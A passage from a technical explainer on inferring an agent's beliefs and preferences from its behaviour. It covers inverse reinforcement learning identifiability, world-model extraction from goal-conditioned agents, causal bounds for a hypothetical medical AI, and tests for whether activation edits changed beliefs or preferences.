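If an agent follows a softmax rule with a known temperature, shaping is the only ambiguity left. Kang credits this result to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar. The analyst therefore needs one more fact about each state, and economists usually supply it by assuming they know the reward of one action there. In a well-known model of bus maintenance, this action is replacing the engine. If we knew that walking is worth 0 to Tom in both places, $\Phi$ would have to be 0 everywhere.

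Kang calls this assumption a normalization rather than a restriction because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls it "far from innocuous". Both are right, but about different uses of the model. If the assumed reward is wrong, the model still fits the observed behaviour perfectly, but it may give wrong predictions when conditions change. Suppose the path deteriorates and reaches the river only 60% of the time, and Tom knows this. The original Tom still walks, since walking is now worth 4.5 and fishing at the lake indefinitely is worth 4. For the Tom who dislikes the walk, walking is worth only 3.5, so he stays at the lake.

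Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning is a machine-learning method meant to identify which part of an agent's apparent reward is shaping. In the version with a guarantee, the reward can depend on the state but not on the action, which would exclude a Tom who simply enjoys walking. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged ant lost the use of two legs. A policy trained to imitate an expert ant failed completely, but an agent trained on the reward inferred by the adversarial method learned a new way to crawl. Kang lists further conditions for the guarantee, including that each action's outcome is certain. Without them, the method may recover only how much worse each action is than the alternatives, which an analyst can already work out from the expert's action probabilities.

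### Watching the agent under different dynamics

Since the two Toms act differently when the path deteriorates, an analyst could learn more about Tom's reward by watching him under both conditions. Suppose the analyst can work out the exact gaps between his Q-values from how often he makes mistakes. When the path is certain to work, the Q-value of walking from the lake is 1 higher than that of fishing there. When he knows the path works 60% of the time, the gap is 0.25. Only one reward function fits both sets of gaps, apart from a constant added to every reward.

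Three results make this idea general:

- Amin and Singh (2016) let the analyst choose the dynamics, the rules for how actions change the state. They showed that a small number of well-chosen experiments can identify the reward as far as is theoretically possible. They assume that the agent acts optimally in each new environment, so it has to know the new dynamics.
- Cao and colleagues (2021) proved that two environments are enough to identify the reward up to a constant if their dynamics differ sufficiently. The agent follows the best softmax policy for each environment's real dynamics, which again means that it knows them.
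- Rolland and colleagues (2022) considered experts who share a reward but act in different environments. If the dynamics differ in the right way (technically, if the transition matrices are linearly independent), the inferred reward carries over to new environments even when it isn't fully identified. Each expert has to know the dynamics of its own environment.

This assumption matters a lot for a fixed policy. If nobody tells Tom that the path has deteriorated, he walks exactly as before and the gap stays at 1. An analyst who thinks Tom knows about the path must find a reward that makes the same behaviour optimal under both conditions. Only one reward does this, apart from a constant. Walking from the lake must in itself be worth 1 more than fishing there, and fishing at the river must be worth 9 more than walking away. Being at the river then has no more value than being at the lake.

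The analyst would conclude that Tom doesn't care about reaching the river and just likes doing what he does. This resembles the reward in Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair, but here the analyst reached it by collecting more data and treating ignorance as a preference. The maze network's input shows the walls, so it at least contains information about how a new maze differs from an old one. But if researchers secretly swapped the effects of moving left and right, the picture would not show it.

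### Estimating rewards and beliefs together

Some methods estimate the agent's reward and its beliefs about the dynamics at the same time. Wei and colleagues do this by choosing the reward and the beliefs $\hat p$ that maximise the average of

$$\log \hat\pi(a \mid s)+\lambda\log \hat p(s' \mid s,a)$$

over the steps an expert was seen to take. Here $\hat\pi$ is the best softmax policy for the estimated reward and beliefs, so the first term is high when they explain the expert's actions. The second is high when the estimated beliefs predict what actually happened next. It comes from a prior that the expert understands the environment, and $\lambda$ sets how strong that prior is.

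Without the second term, the method could pick any combination of reward and optimism on Tom's line $3-3c$, since they all explain his choices equally well. The second term is highest when $c$ is 1, because the path always reaches the river in the data. This term, rather than Tom's choices, leads the method to conclude that he knows the path and gets nothing from the walk itself.

Wei and colleagues tested the method on a five-by-five grid, using 100 runs by an expert who travelled from the bottom-left corner to a goal at the top right. The expert could move only horizontally and vertically. The method estimated the reward as the probability that each square was the goal, so the reward couldn't depend on the action.

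With a very weak prior ($\lambda = 0.001$), the estimated beliefs included impossible diagonal moves, which tended to point towards the goal. The method gave a probability of 0.21 to the true goal and substantial probability to squares far from it. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the goal's probability rose to 0.43, and most of the rest was on nearby squares. A stronger prior reduced the number of impossible moves, but at $\lambda = 10$ the goal's probability was still only 0.41, so more accurate beliefs didn't fully locate the reward.

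A comparison method estimated the dynamics first and then held them fixed while it estimated the reward. It also produced impossible moves, but in fairly random directions. This suggests that the moves towards the goal came from fitting the beliefs to the expert's choices, not just from a shortage of data.

Herman and colleagues (2016) had already developed a method that estimates rewards and dynamics together. Wei and colleagues describe it as roughly equivalent to their own method with little or no prior on accuracy. With such a weak prior, separating the reward from the dynamics depends mostly on the forms assumed for each. For instance, if the reward is assumed not to depend on the action, the analyst can't explain a move as rewarding in itself.

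Wei and colleagues also tested their methods on simulated running and hopping robots, where one of the methods did best in six of nine settings. This is good evidence that the methods produce capable policies, but it is not much evidence about whether they recover the expert's beliefs. In situations the data don't cover, a strong prior on accuracy makes the method plan for the worst dynamics it can find. This makes the learned policy more cautious, but there is no reason to think the expert was equally pessimistic.

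A prior that beliefs are accurate is also a poor choice for an agent whose beliefs someone may have edited. Suppose the path always reaches the river, but an edit lowers Tom's estimate of the probability that it does to 30%, and he stays at the lake. An analyst who assumes that his belief about the path is accurate will conclude that he has come to dislike the walk. If the edit had instead given the walk a reward of −3, he would also have stayed at the lake. An analyst who assumed, as in the tennis study, that his reward was known and unchanged would then conclude that he had come to doubt that the path reaches the river. Both analysts would be wrong, even though their models would fit everything he did.

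## Agents tested on many stated goals

Both of Tom's analysts went wrong because each had to assume either his beliefs or his goal to infer the other. If Tom followed instructions, an analyst could set his goal instead of guessing it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent's responses to many stated goals can reveal its world model. The paper presents this as the missing counterpart to planning, which derives a policy from a goal and a world model, and inverse reinforcement learning, which derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Its method derives a world model from a policy and a goal.

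Each agent receives as input a goal and the history of what it has seen and done. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its *depth* is the number of sub-goals in the longest one. The environment has finitely many states, and its rules never change. The agent sees the current state in full, can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions.

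The theorem also requires the agent to be competent. An agent has a *failure rate* of at most $\delta$ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. For example, if the best possible agent succeeds 80% of the time, a failure rate of 0.25 allows a success rate as low as 60%. If an agent meets this standard for all goals up to depth $n$, its policy alone determines the environment's transition probabilities to within a known error.

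### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose again that the path reaches the river 60% of the time. Tom knows this, but the analyst doesn't know what Tom thinks. The analyst gives him a goal that he can achieve in either of two ways:

- Fish once as a signal, then walk from the lake ten times and reach the river on at most $k$ of those walks.
- Walk once as a signal, then walk from the lake ten times and reach the river on more than $k$ of those walks.

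The signal doesn't count as one of the ten walks, and Tom returns to the lake after each arrival. He can't influence how many walks succeed, so he can only choose the likelier alternative. His first action shows which one he chose.

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ arrivals | Chance of more than $k$ | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | 83% | Walk |
| 5 | 37% | 63% | Walk |
| 6 | 62% | 38% | Fish |
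| 7 | 83% | 17% | Fish |

The analyst raises $k$ from zero until Tom's first action changes at 6, then divides 6 by the ten walks to get 0.6. This works because a flawless agent switches at the median number of arrivals, which is always within one of the average. The analyst can recover all the transition probabilities by repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome.

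Tom never has to finish the ten walks, because the analyst uses only his first action. Richens and colleagues also point out that the analyst can search for the switch by halving the range each time. For ten walks, this takes at most four questions.

A less reliable agent may switch a little early or late. With a failure rate of 0.5, Tom could switch at 5, 6 or 7, so the analyst's estimate could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7. The general bound is

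$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}},$$

where $P$ is the true probability of a transition and $\hat P$ is the estimate. If $P$ is 0.5, $n$ is 51 and the agent never falls short of the best possible performance, the error is at most $\sqrt{0.5/50}=0.1$. Each attempt uses two sub-goals and the signal uses one, so a depth of 51 allows 25 attempts. The bound is loose for such an agent. Its switch is within one arrival of the average, so the error is really at most 1/25, or 0.04.

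Longer goals can compensate for a high failure rate. With $\delta=0.9$, the bound is 0.32 at a depth of 51 but only 0.032 at a depth of 5,001. In 2,500 attempts, an agent with a badly wrong estimate would sometimes choose an alternative that almost never happens, and its success rate would then be much less than a tenth of the best possible.

The bound is less useful for rare transitions. If a transition has a 1% chance, the error at a depth of 51 can reach 2 percentage points, even for a flawless agent. An agent can therefore do well on these goals without knowing much about rare transitions.

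The proof needs the agent to be good only at the small family of goals that the analyst uses, not at every goal up to depth $n$. This matters because, as *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves, if a deterministic, memoryless policy isn't optimal, no bound below 1 on its failure rate holds at every depth.

### Agents with imperfect world models

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. Their agents learned a world model from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement and then made the best plan according to that model. The researchers trained ten agents for each amount of experience.

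The extraction algorithm had access only to the agents' choices. It was a simpler version of the method, which compares a run of successes with a run of failures. For Tom, ten arrivals in a row have a probability of 0.006, which is between the probabilities of five failures in a row (0.010) and six (0.004). He therefore switches at six failures, and the algorithm's formula converts this into an estimate of 0.60.

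The average errors in the extracted probabilities were:

| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The method still worked fairly well because the agents did well on average. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, later proved that a low average failure rate over the test goals guarantees a small average error.

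Richens and colleagues measured these errors against the true environment. But the agents chose according to their own world models, so their choices could reveal only those models. For the least experienced agents, making the goals deeper reduced the error only from 0.171 to 0.155. At the greatest depth, more experience reduced it from 0.155 to 0.031. Most of the error at that depth therefore probably came from what the agents had learned, not from the extraction. This suggests that the method can detect false beliefs, which would make it useful for studying edits.

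### Agents with only immediate goals

A companion theorem shows why the goals need several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that when an agent chooses optimally for goals it must achieve on the next step, its policy puts no limit on any individual transition probability.

Suppose the analyst tells Tom to be at the river after his next action. If fishing never takes him there, he should walk whether walking gets him there 90% of the time or 1%. His choice shows which action is more likely to succeed, but not how likely either one is.

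The proof relies on the special case in which all actions have exactly the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, so any pattern of choices is compatible with any probability from 0 to 1. Tom's choice alone doesn't limit any one probability, but an analyst who already knew one could use the choice to limit another. If fishing from a drifting boat took him to the river 20% of the time, his decision to walk would show that the path works at least 20% of the time.

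This theorem doesn't apply directly to the maze network, which pursues cheese that may be many steps away. The network has a related limitation, though, because its goal is built in. An analyst can't have it choose between at most six successes and more than six, so there is no switch to observe. Its lack of memory is less of an obstacle, since the method uses only the first action. After the signal, the best plan is to go back to the start and try again.

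Treating the position of the cheese in the picture as a stated goal doesn't make the network compare two probabilities. It also makes the edit to channel 55 harder to classify, because the edit might then have changed the network's belief about which goal it was given.

### Chance and hidden states

Many real policies choose at random between actions and see only part of the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases, but only for failure rates below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that chooses between the two alternatives by tossing a fair coin always achieves at least half the best possible success rate, yet its choices give no evidence of its beliefs. The new bound is also weaker. For a probability of 0.5, 25 attempts and no failures, it is about 0.18 instead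 of 0.1.

For agents that don't choose at random, Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. The original pair of alternatives covers every possible order of successes and failures, about 34 million sequences for 25 attempts. Cifuentes shows that goals with two sequences are enough, one of all successes and one of all failures.

The result for hidden states is stranger than it sounds. It holds even if the agent sees exactly the same thing wherever it is. The goals refer to the true states, and an agent that wanders at random will eventually make all the required attempts. It only has to know which alternative is likelier, and it may achieve the goal without ever finding out. If the goals referred to what the agent sees, an agent with the same view everywhere could be optimal without knowing any transition probability. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models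 in POMDPs with episodic resets*, take a different approach, in which the analyst can restart the agent and test it repeatedly. They recover a model of what the agent will observe. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the state.)

The edits to the maze network and the two-door agents may have changed a belief about where the cheese is now, rather than a belief about how actions change the world. Nayebi's method for hidden states can measure beliefs about the current state by having the agent choose between a bet on a future observation and a lottery with a known chance of winning. A single lottery with a 50% chance shows only whether the agent thinks the observation is more likely than not. If the agent makes no mistakes, ten lotteries with evenly spaced chances are enough to estimate the probability it assigns to the observation with a typical error of at most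 0.05.

Agent A has prior odds of 9 to 1 for the right door, so it would rather bet on finding cheese there than take any lottery with a chance of winning below 0.9. Agent B has even prior odds, so it would switch to the lottery at 0.5. These different thresholds would distinguish the agents only if B cared about nothing except winning.

Suppose B also values a win nine times as much when the cheese is on the right. The bet is then worth 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 to B. A win in the lottery is worth 5 on average, because the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. B therefore switches at 4.5/5 = 0.9, as A does. Stating a goal helps distinguish A from B only if the agent sets its old preferences aside while pursuing that goal.

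### Comparing an agent before and after an edit

These results suggest a test for activation edits, though none of these researchers carried it out. The analyst extracts the agent's transition probabilities, applies the edit, and extracts them again using the same goals. The edit looks like a belief edit if the probabilities change, and like a preference edit if they stay the same but the agent behaves differently when it isn't given a goal.

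Two kinds of edit kept Tom at the lake before. Here, the belief edit lowers his estimate of the path's reliability from 60% to 30%, and the preference edit gives the walk a reward of −1.

| Tom | When left to himself | Switches at | Extracted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Walks to the river | 6 | 0.6 |
| Path seems less reliable | Stays at the lake | 3 | 0.3 |
| Walk is unpleasant | Stays at the lake | 6 | 0.6 |

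Tom's dislike of walking doesn't affect the test much because both alternatives require ten walks. But Tom must still be willing to pursue the stated goal, and the test doesn't work on an agent that can't take a stated goal as input.

Another difficulty is that the theorem guarantees an accurate model only of the true environment, and only if the agent is competent. Tom is not competent after the belief edit. At $k=3$, he chooses "at most three arrivals", which has a 5% chance, over an alternative with a 95% chance. His failure rate is about 0.94, and at this depth the theorem allows an error of up to 0.64. The extracted 0.3 is consistent with that bound, but the theorem implies only that something is wrong with Tom's performance, not that he believes the value is 0.3.

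Richens and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the agent is competent according to its own world model, whether or not that model is true. The same algorithm then recovers that model, with the same error bound. Under this assumption, the 0.3 is Tom's estimate of the path.

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) similarly assumes that people who control robots act almost optimally given their beliefs about the controls, and it uses their actions on known tasks to infer which of those beliefs are mistaken. For an edited agent, however, the assumption needs support, because the edit might have damaged the agent's planning or its willingness to follow instructions.

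Lu and colleagues show that if an agent does badly enough on a set of goals, one can construct a false world model under which the same behaviour counts as competent. They therefore make no claim about whether poor performance comes from bad planning or a wrong model.

### Checks on the result

Two checks would make the before-and-after comparison more convincing. First, when $k$ is 10, Tom can't reach the river more than ten times in ten walks, whatever he believes about the path, so if he chooses "more than $k$", he isn't pursuing the stated goal competently. Second, the analyst can swap the signals, so that walking first means "at most $k$". A belief about the path should lead to the same estimate either way, but if the edit only made Tom want to walk first, the estimate will jump from one extreme to the other.

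An agent may also partly keep its old preference when given a new goal. Suppose Tom still believes that the path works 60% of the time, but a win through many arrivals is worth nine times as much to him as a win through few. With ten walks he switches at 8, which looks like a belief of 0.8. With 1,000 walks he switches at about 620, which looks like a belief of 0.62. A real belief of 0.8 would give roughly 0.8 at both lengths. Repetition therefore helps distinguish the preference from a belief here, but it couldn't for the two-door agents because their cheese stays in place throughout the episode.

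Even so, an elaborate enough preference can produce the same choices as a belief at every length. Tom could believe the path works 60% of the time and act as if it worked 30% of the time, but only if each additional arrival made a win 3.5 times less valuable to him. This is the reweighting rule with the number of arrivals as the state. His choices alone can't rule out such a preference, though few people would seriously propose it.

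To look for damaged planning, the analyst could ask separately about the chance of reaching the river and the chance of returning to the lake. If these are the only two outcomes, coherent probabilities should add up to about 1. The analyst could also check whether unrelated transitions have changed. A change confined to the path would be better evidence for a belief edit than errors throughout the model.

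Lu and colleagues' method could help with the second check. It uses the true probability of each transition to certify the transitions where the agent's choices agree with reality. In one test, they put a key and a door at certified transitions in a maze of 625 states, and the agent reliably fetched the key and unlocked the door. When they put a pen and paper at uncertified ones, the agent often got stuck in loops. An analyst could compare the certified transitions before and after an edit to find where something went wrong, though a lost certificate wouldn't explain what.

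An unchanged model is inconclusive evidence for a preference edit, because the edit could have changed the agent's belief about its current location, or about an event too rare for the test to measure. A neural network might also use different computations for stated goals and for its default behavior, and the edit might affect only the computations for default behavior. Even a perfect extraction shows only that the policy contains certain information. Richens and colleagues note that this doesn't establish whether the agent uses the information to plan, or what it knows in any deeper sense.

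## A medical AI moved to a new environment

Stated goals let an analyst check Tom's beliefs about the path directly. An observer who can only watch an agent at its usual work learns much less, even if the observer knows the agent's values and can assume its beliefs about its usual environment are correct. Bellot and colleagues show this with a hypothetical medical AI.

The AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. Its goal is for patients to recover, and the observer can see whether they do. It learned in training exactly how often each treatment works. Its developers now want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at the high level (in this example, high is better).

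### Two causal models of the same patients

Bellot and colleagues represent the AI's beliefs as a *structural causal model*. In such a model, each observed variable has a function that computes its value from other observed variables and hidden factors. The model also includes a probability distribution over the hidden factors. No variable can affect itself, even indirectly. An *intervention* replaces one variable's function with a constant and leaves the other functions unchanged. The second drug is an intervention on blood pressure.

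The hidden factor here is the patient's type. There are five types, all equally common, and the AI could hold either of two models of how they respond. The table shows who recovers:

| Type | Blood pressure in training | Training, both models: treatment 0, 1 | Pressure fixed high, model 1: treatment 0, 1 | Pressure fixed high, model 2: treatment 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | No, yes | No, yes | No, yes |
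| 2 | Low | No, yes | No, no | Yes, no |
| 3 | Low | Yes, no | No, yes | Yes, no |
| 4 | High | Yes, yes | Yes, yes | Yes, yes |
| 5 | Low | No, no | No, yes | Yes, no |
| Share who recover | | 40%, 60% | 20%, 80% | 80%, 40% |

The two models make the same predictions about everything that happens in training, where treatment 1 is better. Once the second drug keeps blood pressure high, treatment 1 is still better under model 1, but treatment 0 is better under model 2. Types 1 and 4 respond as before, because their blood pressure was already high. The models differ only on types 2, 3 and 5, which never have high blood pressure in training.

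Among the training patients who already had high blood pressure, treatment 1 cured all and treatment 0 cured half. These results are not enough to predict the AI's choice, because those patients were all of type 1 or type 4, and the AI may believe that the other types would respond differently.

An AI is *grounded* in an environment if, for each action it could take, its model assigns the true probability to every combination of observed variables. Both models meet this condition in training. For example, both assign a probability of 0.4 to a patient having high blood pressure and recovering on treatment 1. Grounding doesn't require the AI to be right about interventions that never happened in training. Bellot and colleagues think it may be reasonable to assume that an AI is grounded in an environment if it was trained there by reinforcement learning. The observer also needs data on both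 treatments, so the AI must have tried both before settling on the better one.

The AI's choice is uncertain only if its input contains something new, such as an entry for the second drug in the patient's record. A fixed policy whose only input was a blood pressure reading would treat high pressure caused by the drug exactly as it treated high pressure in training. Its choice would be easy to predict, even if it was bad for the patients.

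### When an observer can rule out an action

Suppose the AI took action $d$ in every training case. Let $h_d$ be the share of cases in which the variable that the intervention will fix already has its new value. Let $j_d$ be the share in which this is true and the AI also receives the input it will face in the new environment. Let $m_d$ be its average utility in the cases that $j_d$ counts, on a scale from 0 to 1. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can rule out action $d^*$ in the new environment if and only if some other action $d$ satisfies

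$$\frac{m_d\,j_d}{j_d+1-h_d}-\frac{m_{d^*}\,j_{d^*}+1-h_{d^*}}{j_{d^*}+1-h_{d^*}}>0.$$

The left side is the smallest advantage of $d$ over $d^*$ across all grounded models. If no action satisfies the condition, some grounded model makes $d^*$ at least as good as every alternative.

In the medical example, blood pressure is the only other variable, so $j_d$ equals $h_d$ for each treatment. Both denominators are then 1, and the left side becomes

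$$m_d\,h_d-\left(m_{d^*}\,h_{d^*}+1-h_{d^*}\right).$$

The lower bound assumes the worst case for $d$ and the best case for $d^*$ among patients who didn't have high blood pressure in training, who make up 60% of the population. Patients with high blood pressure who recovered on treatment 1 make up 40% of the population, and in the worst case nobody else would recover on it. Those who recovered on treatment 0 make up 20%, and in the best case everyone without high blood pressure would recover on it too. The advantage of treatment 1 is therefore at least 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4. The same calculation for treatment 0 gives 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8.

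Both numbers are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Model 2 is the worst case for treatment 1, with recovery rates of 40% and 80%. The training data do tighten the bounds, which would both be −1 without them.

The formula also shows how closely the new environment must resemble training for the observer to rule out treatment 0. Among patients with high blood pressure, treatment 1 has a recovery rate 50 percentage points higher than treatment 0, so these patients would have to make up more than two-thirds of the training population. Even if treatment 1 cured all of them and treatment 0 cured none, they would have to make up more than half.

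### What further assumptions add

Data from several environments can tighten the bounds. Suppose the new patients will all have high blood pressure and low cholesterol, but only 20% of the training patients had both. The observer then has to make guesses about the other 80%. If the AI is also grounded in a clinic where a diet gave everyone low cholesterol and 40% of patients had high blood pressure, that share falls to 60%. Bellot and colleagues prove that adding an environment never loosens the bounds.

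Bellot and colleagues also point to Richens and Everitt's 2024 result that an agent able to adapt to enough different changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. Like the extraction of Tom's world model, this requires the agent to perform well in every test.

Knowing the causal structure also helps. If the AI believed that no hidden factor affected both blood pressure and recovery, it would expect high pressure to have the same effect whether or not a drug caused it. Treatment 1 would then cure everyone and treatment 0 would cure half, so the observer could rule out treatment 0. The patient types violate this assumption, because type determines both blood pressure and recovery. Bellot and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that a measured third variable accounts for the hidden link, and still get tighter bounds.

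Weaker or different assumptions mostly give looser bounds:

| What the observer assumes | Least advantage of treatment 1 | Least advantage of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is grounded, and the drug fixes everyone's pressure high | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Its training beliefs may be wrong by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It pursues its own measure of health, which is positive for at least 90% of patients who recover | −0.64 | −0.82 |
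| It knows only that 90% of the new patients have high pressure | −0.55 | −1 |
| It knows only that something about blood pressure has changed | −1 | −1 |

Bellot and colleagues estimated the second row by sampling possible beliefs. An exact calculation gives −0.6 and −0.9, because each of the relevant probabilities can be wrong by 0.1.

The third row matters most for edits, because a preference edit would give the AI a utility that differs from the one the observer measures. If the observer knows nothing about how the two utilities are related, both bounds fall to −1.

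### Harm and fairness as the AI sees them

Two grounded AIs can also disagree about whether a treatment harms patients, even in the training environment. Bellot and colleagues count a treatment as harmful to a patient who doesn't recover on it but would have recovered on the alternative. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient, so the recovery rates only limit the probability of harm. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the limits for treatment $d$ compared with $d_0$, where $E_d[Y]$ is the share of patients who recover on treatment $d$:

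$$\max\left(0,\;E_{d_0}[Y]-E_d[Y]\right)\;\le\;\text{harm}\;\le\;\min\left(E_{d_0}[Y],\;1-E_d[Y]\right).$$

(Bellot and colleagues cite this result but print the limits on the probability that both treatments would work.)

The AI could believe that treatment 1 harms anywhere from 0% to 40% of patients compared with treatment 0. It could believe that treatment 0 harms anywhere from 20% to 60% of patients compared with treatment 1. If the AI measures blood pressure before treating anyone, applying the limits separately to patients with high and low pressure narrows these ranges to 0–20% and 20–40%.

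An observer can learn even less about fairness from an AI's behaviour. Bellot and colleagues call an AI's decision fair if the AI believes that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group, for instance the other sex. Suppose a treatment works for 70% of women. A grounded AI could believe that the same patients would have recovered up to 70 percentage points less often as men, or up to 30 points more often. The range is always 100 points wide and always includes zero, so an observer can never conclude that the AI intends to be unfair, or that it is close to fair. Bellot and colleagues' limits for a measure of direct discrimination, which compares the groups while holding everything else fixed, also always include zero.

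### Choosing a test for an edited AI

An AI that is grounded and wants patients to recover will choose treatment 1 in training. If an edit makes it choose treatment 0 there, then it is no longer grounded, no longer wants patients to recover, or both, and we can't tell which from its choices alone.

An edit can also leave training behaviour unchanged but change what the AI does elsewhere. Suppose the unedited AI holds model 1. A belief edit could replace model 1 with model 2, and nobody watching the AI in training would notice. A preference edit could keep model 1 but make the AI dislike combining treatment 1 with the second drug, by subtracting 0.7 from the utility of that combination. This edit would also go unnoticed in training, because no training patient takes the second drug.

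Both edited AIs would choose treatment 0 for patients who take the drug. After the belief edit, the AI would expect 0.4 from treatment 1 and 0.8 from treatment 0. After the preference edit, it would expect 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 from treatment 1 and 0.2 from treatment 0. Testing an edited AI on these patients would therefore show that something had changed, but not whether its beliefs or its preferences had been edited.

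The analyst needs a situation in which the blood pressure is high but the drug is absent. Suppose a special diet raises everyone's blood pressure to the same level and has no other effect on recovery:

| AI | Training | Drug raises pressure | Diet raises pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 |
| Belief edit | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 | Treatment 0 |
| Preference edit | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |

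The diet separates the two accounts because the belief is about blood pressure and the preference is about the drug. The toll at the two doors worked in a similar way, since it had nothing to do with where the cheese was. A more elaborate preference could still produce the same behavior as the belief edit. For example, the AI might dislike using treatment 1 on anyone whose blood pressure someone had deliberately raised.

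Not every new environment gives a useful test. If a different drug fixed everyone's blood pressure at the low level, then under model 1, treatment 0 would work 60% of the time and treatment 1 would work 40% of the time. Under model 2, both treatments would work 40% of the time. An AI that chose treatment 0 could therefore hold either model.

The test's value also depends on how precisely the analyst states each account beforehand. "The edit changed some belief about blood pressure" is compatible with either treatment, so no choice could count against it. "The edit replaced model 1 with model 2" predicts treatment 0 in both tests, so it could turn out to be wrong. But the analyst can't infer model 2 from training behaviour, which fits model 1 equally well. The prediction needs other evidence, such as what the researchers know about the edited activations or how the AI behaved in earlier tests.

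This makes it hard to decide how unfamiliar the test environment should be. If it is similar to the training environment, the observer can often work out what each account predicts, but the predictions will usually be the same. The predictions are more likely to differ in a very different environment, but they are also harder to work out.

For a language model, it would be easier to ask what it would do if everyone's blood pressure were high. Bellot and colleagues mention asking the model but warn that its answer might not match its later behaviour.

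### Failure to generalise

In an unfamiliar environment, an edited network may fail to generalise, which means that what it learned in training doesn't produce sensible behaviour on the new input. Its choice may then not reflect a stable belief or preference. This is a serious possibility for activation edits, which Levine describes as "often brittle and unreliable". Bellot and colleagues assume that a single causal model accounts for the AI's behaviour both in training and afterwards, so their bounds don't cover this case. They acknowledge that some systems may not be that consistent.

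For example, the edit might make the medical AI choose treatment 0 whenever a patient's record contains an unfamiliar entry. Its choices in the drug and diet tests would then match those of an AI that held model 2. To check for this, the analyst could add another unfamiliar but harmless entry to the records, such as a vitamin that doesn't affect blood pressure or recovery. The belief and preference accounts both predict treatment 1 for these patients. If the AI chose treatment 0, neither account would be right as stated.

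A defender of the belief account could reply that the AI must think the vitamin raises blood pressure, and could always add another belief like this. Lu and colleagues warn that without some external check, a model recovered from behaviour may be only a rationalisation of that behaviour. One check is whether the extra belief predicts anything new. If the AI thinks the vitamin raises blood pressure, it should expect higher readings from patients who take it, and a probe or a direct question might show whether it does. If every unfamiliar entry requires its own extra belief, the belief account no longer helps to predict what the AI will do.

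As with the toll, the analyst should also run every test on the unedited network. Random edits of the same size are another useful control because they show how often disruption alone produces the same choice. Changing details that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which the record lists the treatments, can expose erratic behaviour. None of these checks would catch every failure, because a network can also fail consistently in a way that looks like a belief or a preference.

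An analyst who knows the agent's world model and decision procedure may still be unable to explain its poor performance. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) divides an agent's shortfall from the best possible performance into two parts. One part would remain if the same decision procedure had a perfect world model, and the other comes from errors in its actual model. The paper constructs a family of environments in which the total shortfall is always the same and the agent's experience is identical, however long it is observed, but the decision procedure can account for anywhere from none to all of the shortfall.

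The environments can differ only in what would happen if the agent took actions that it never takes. The agent's world model may even be exactly right about everything the agent encounters. To find the cause of a bad result, an analyst may therefore have to try those other actions. For the medical AI, this would mean finding out how patients taking the second drug do on the treatment that the AI didn't choose.
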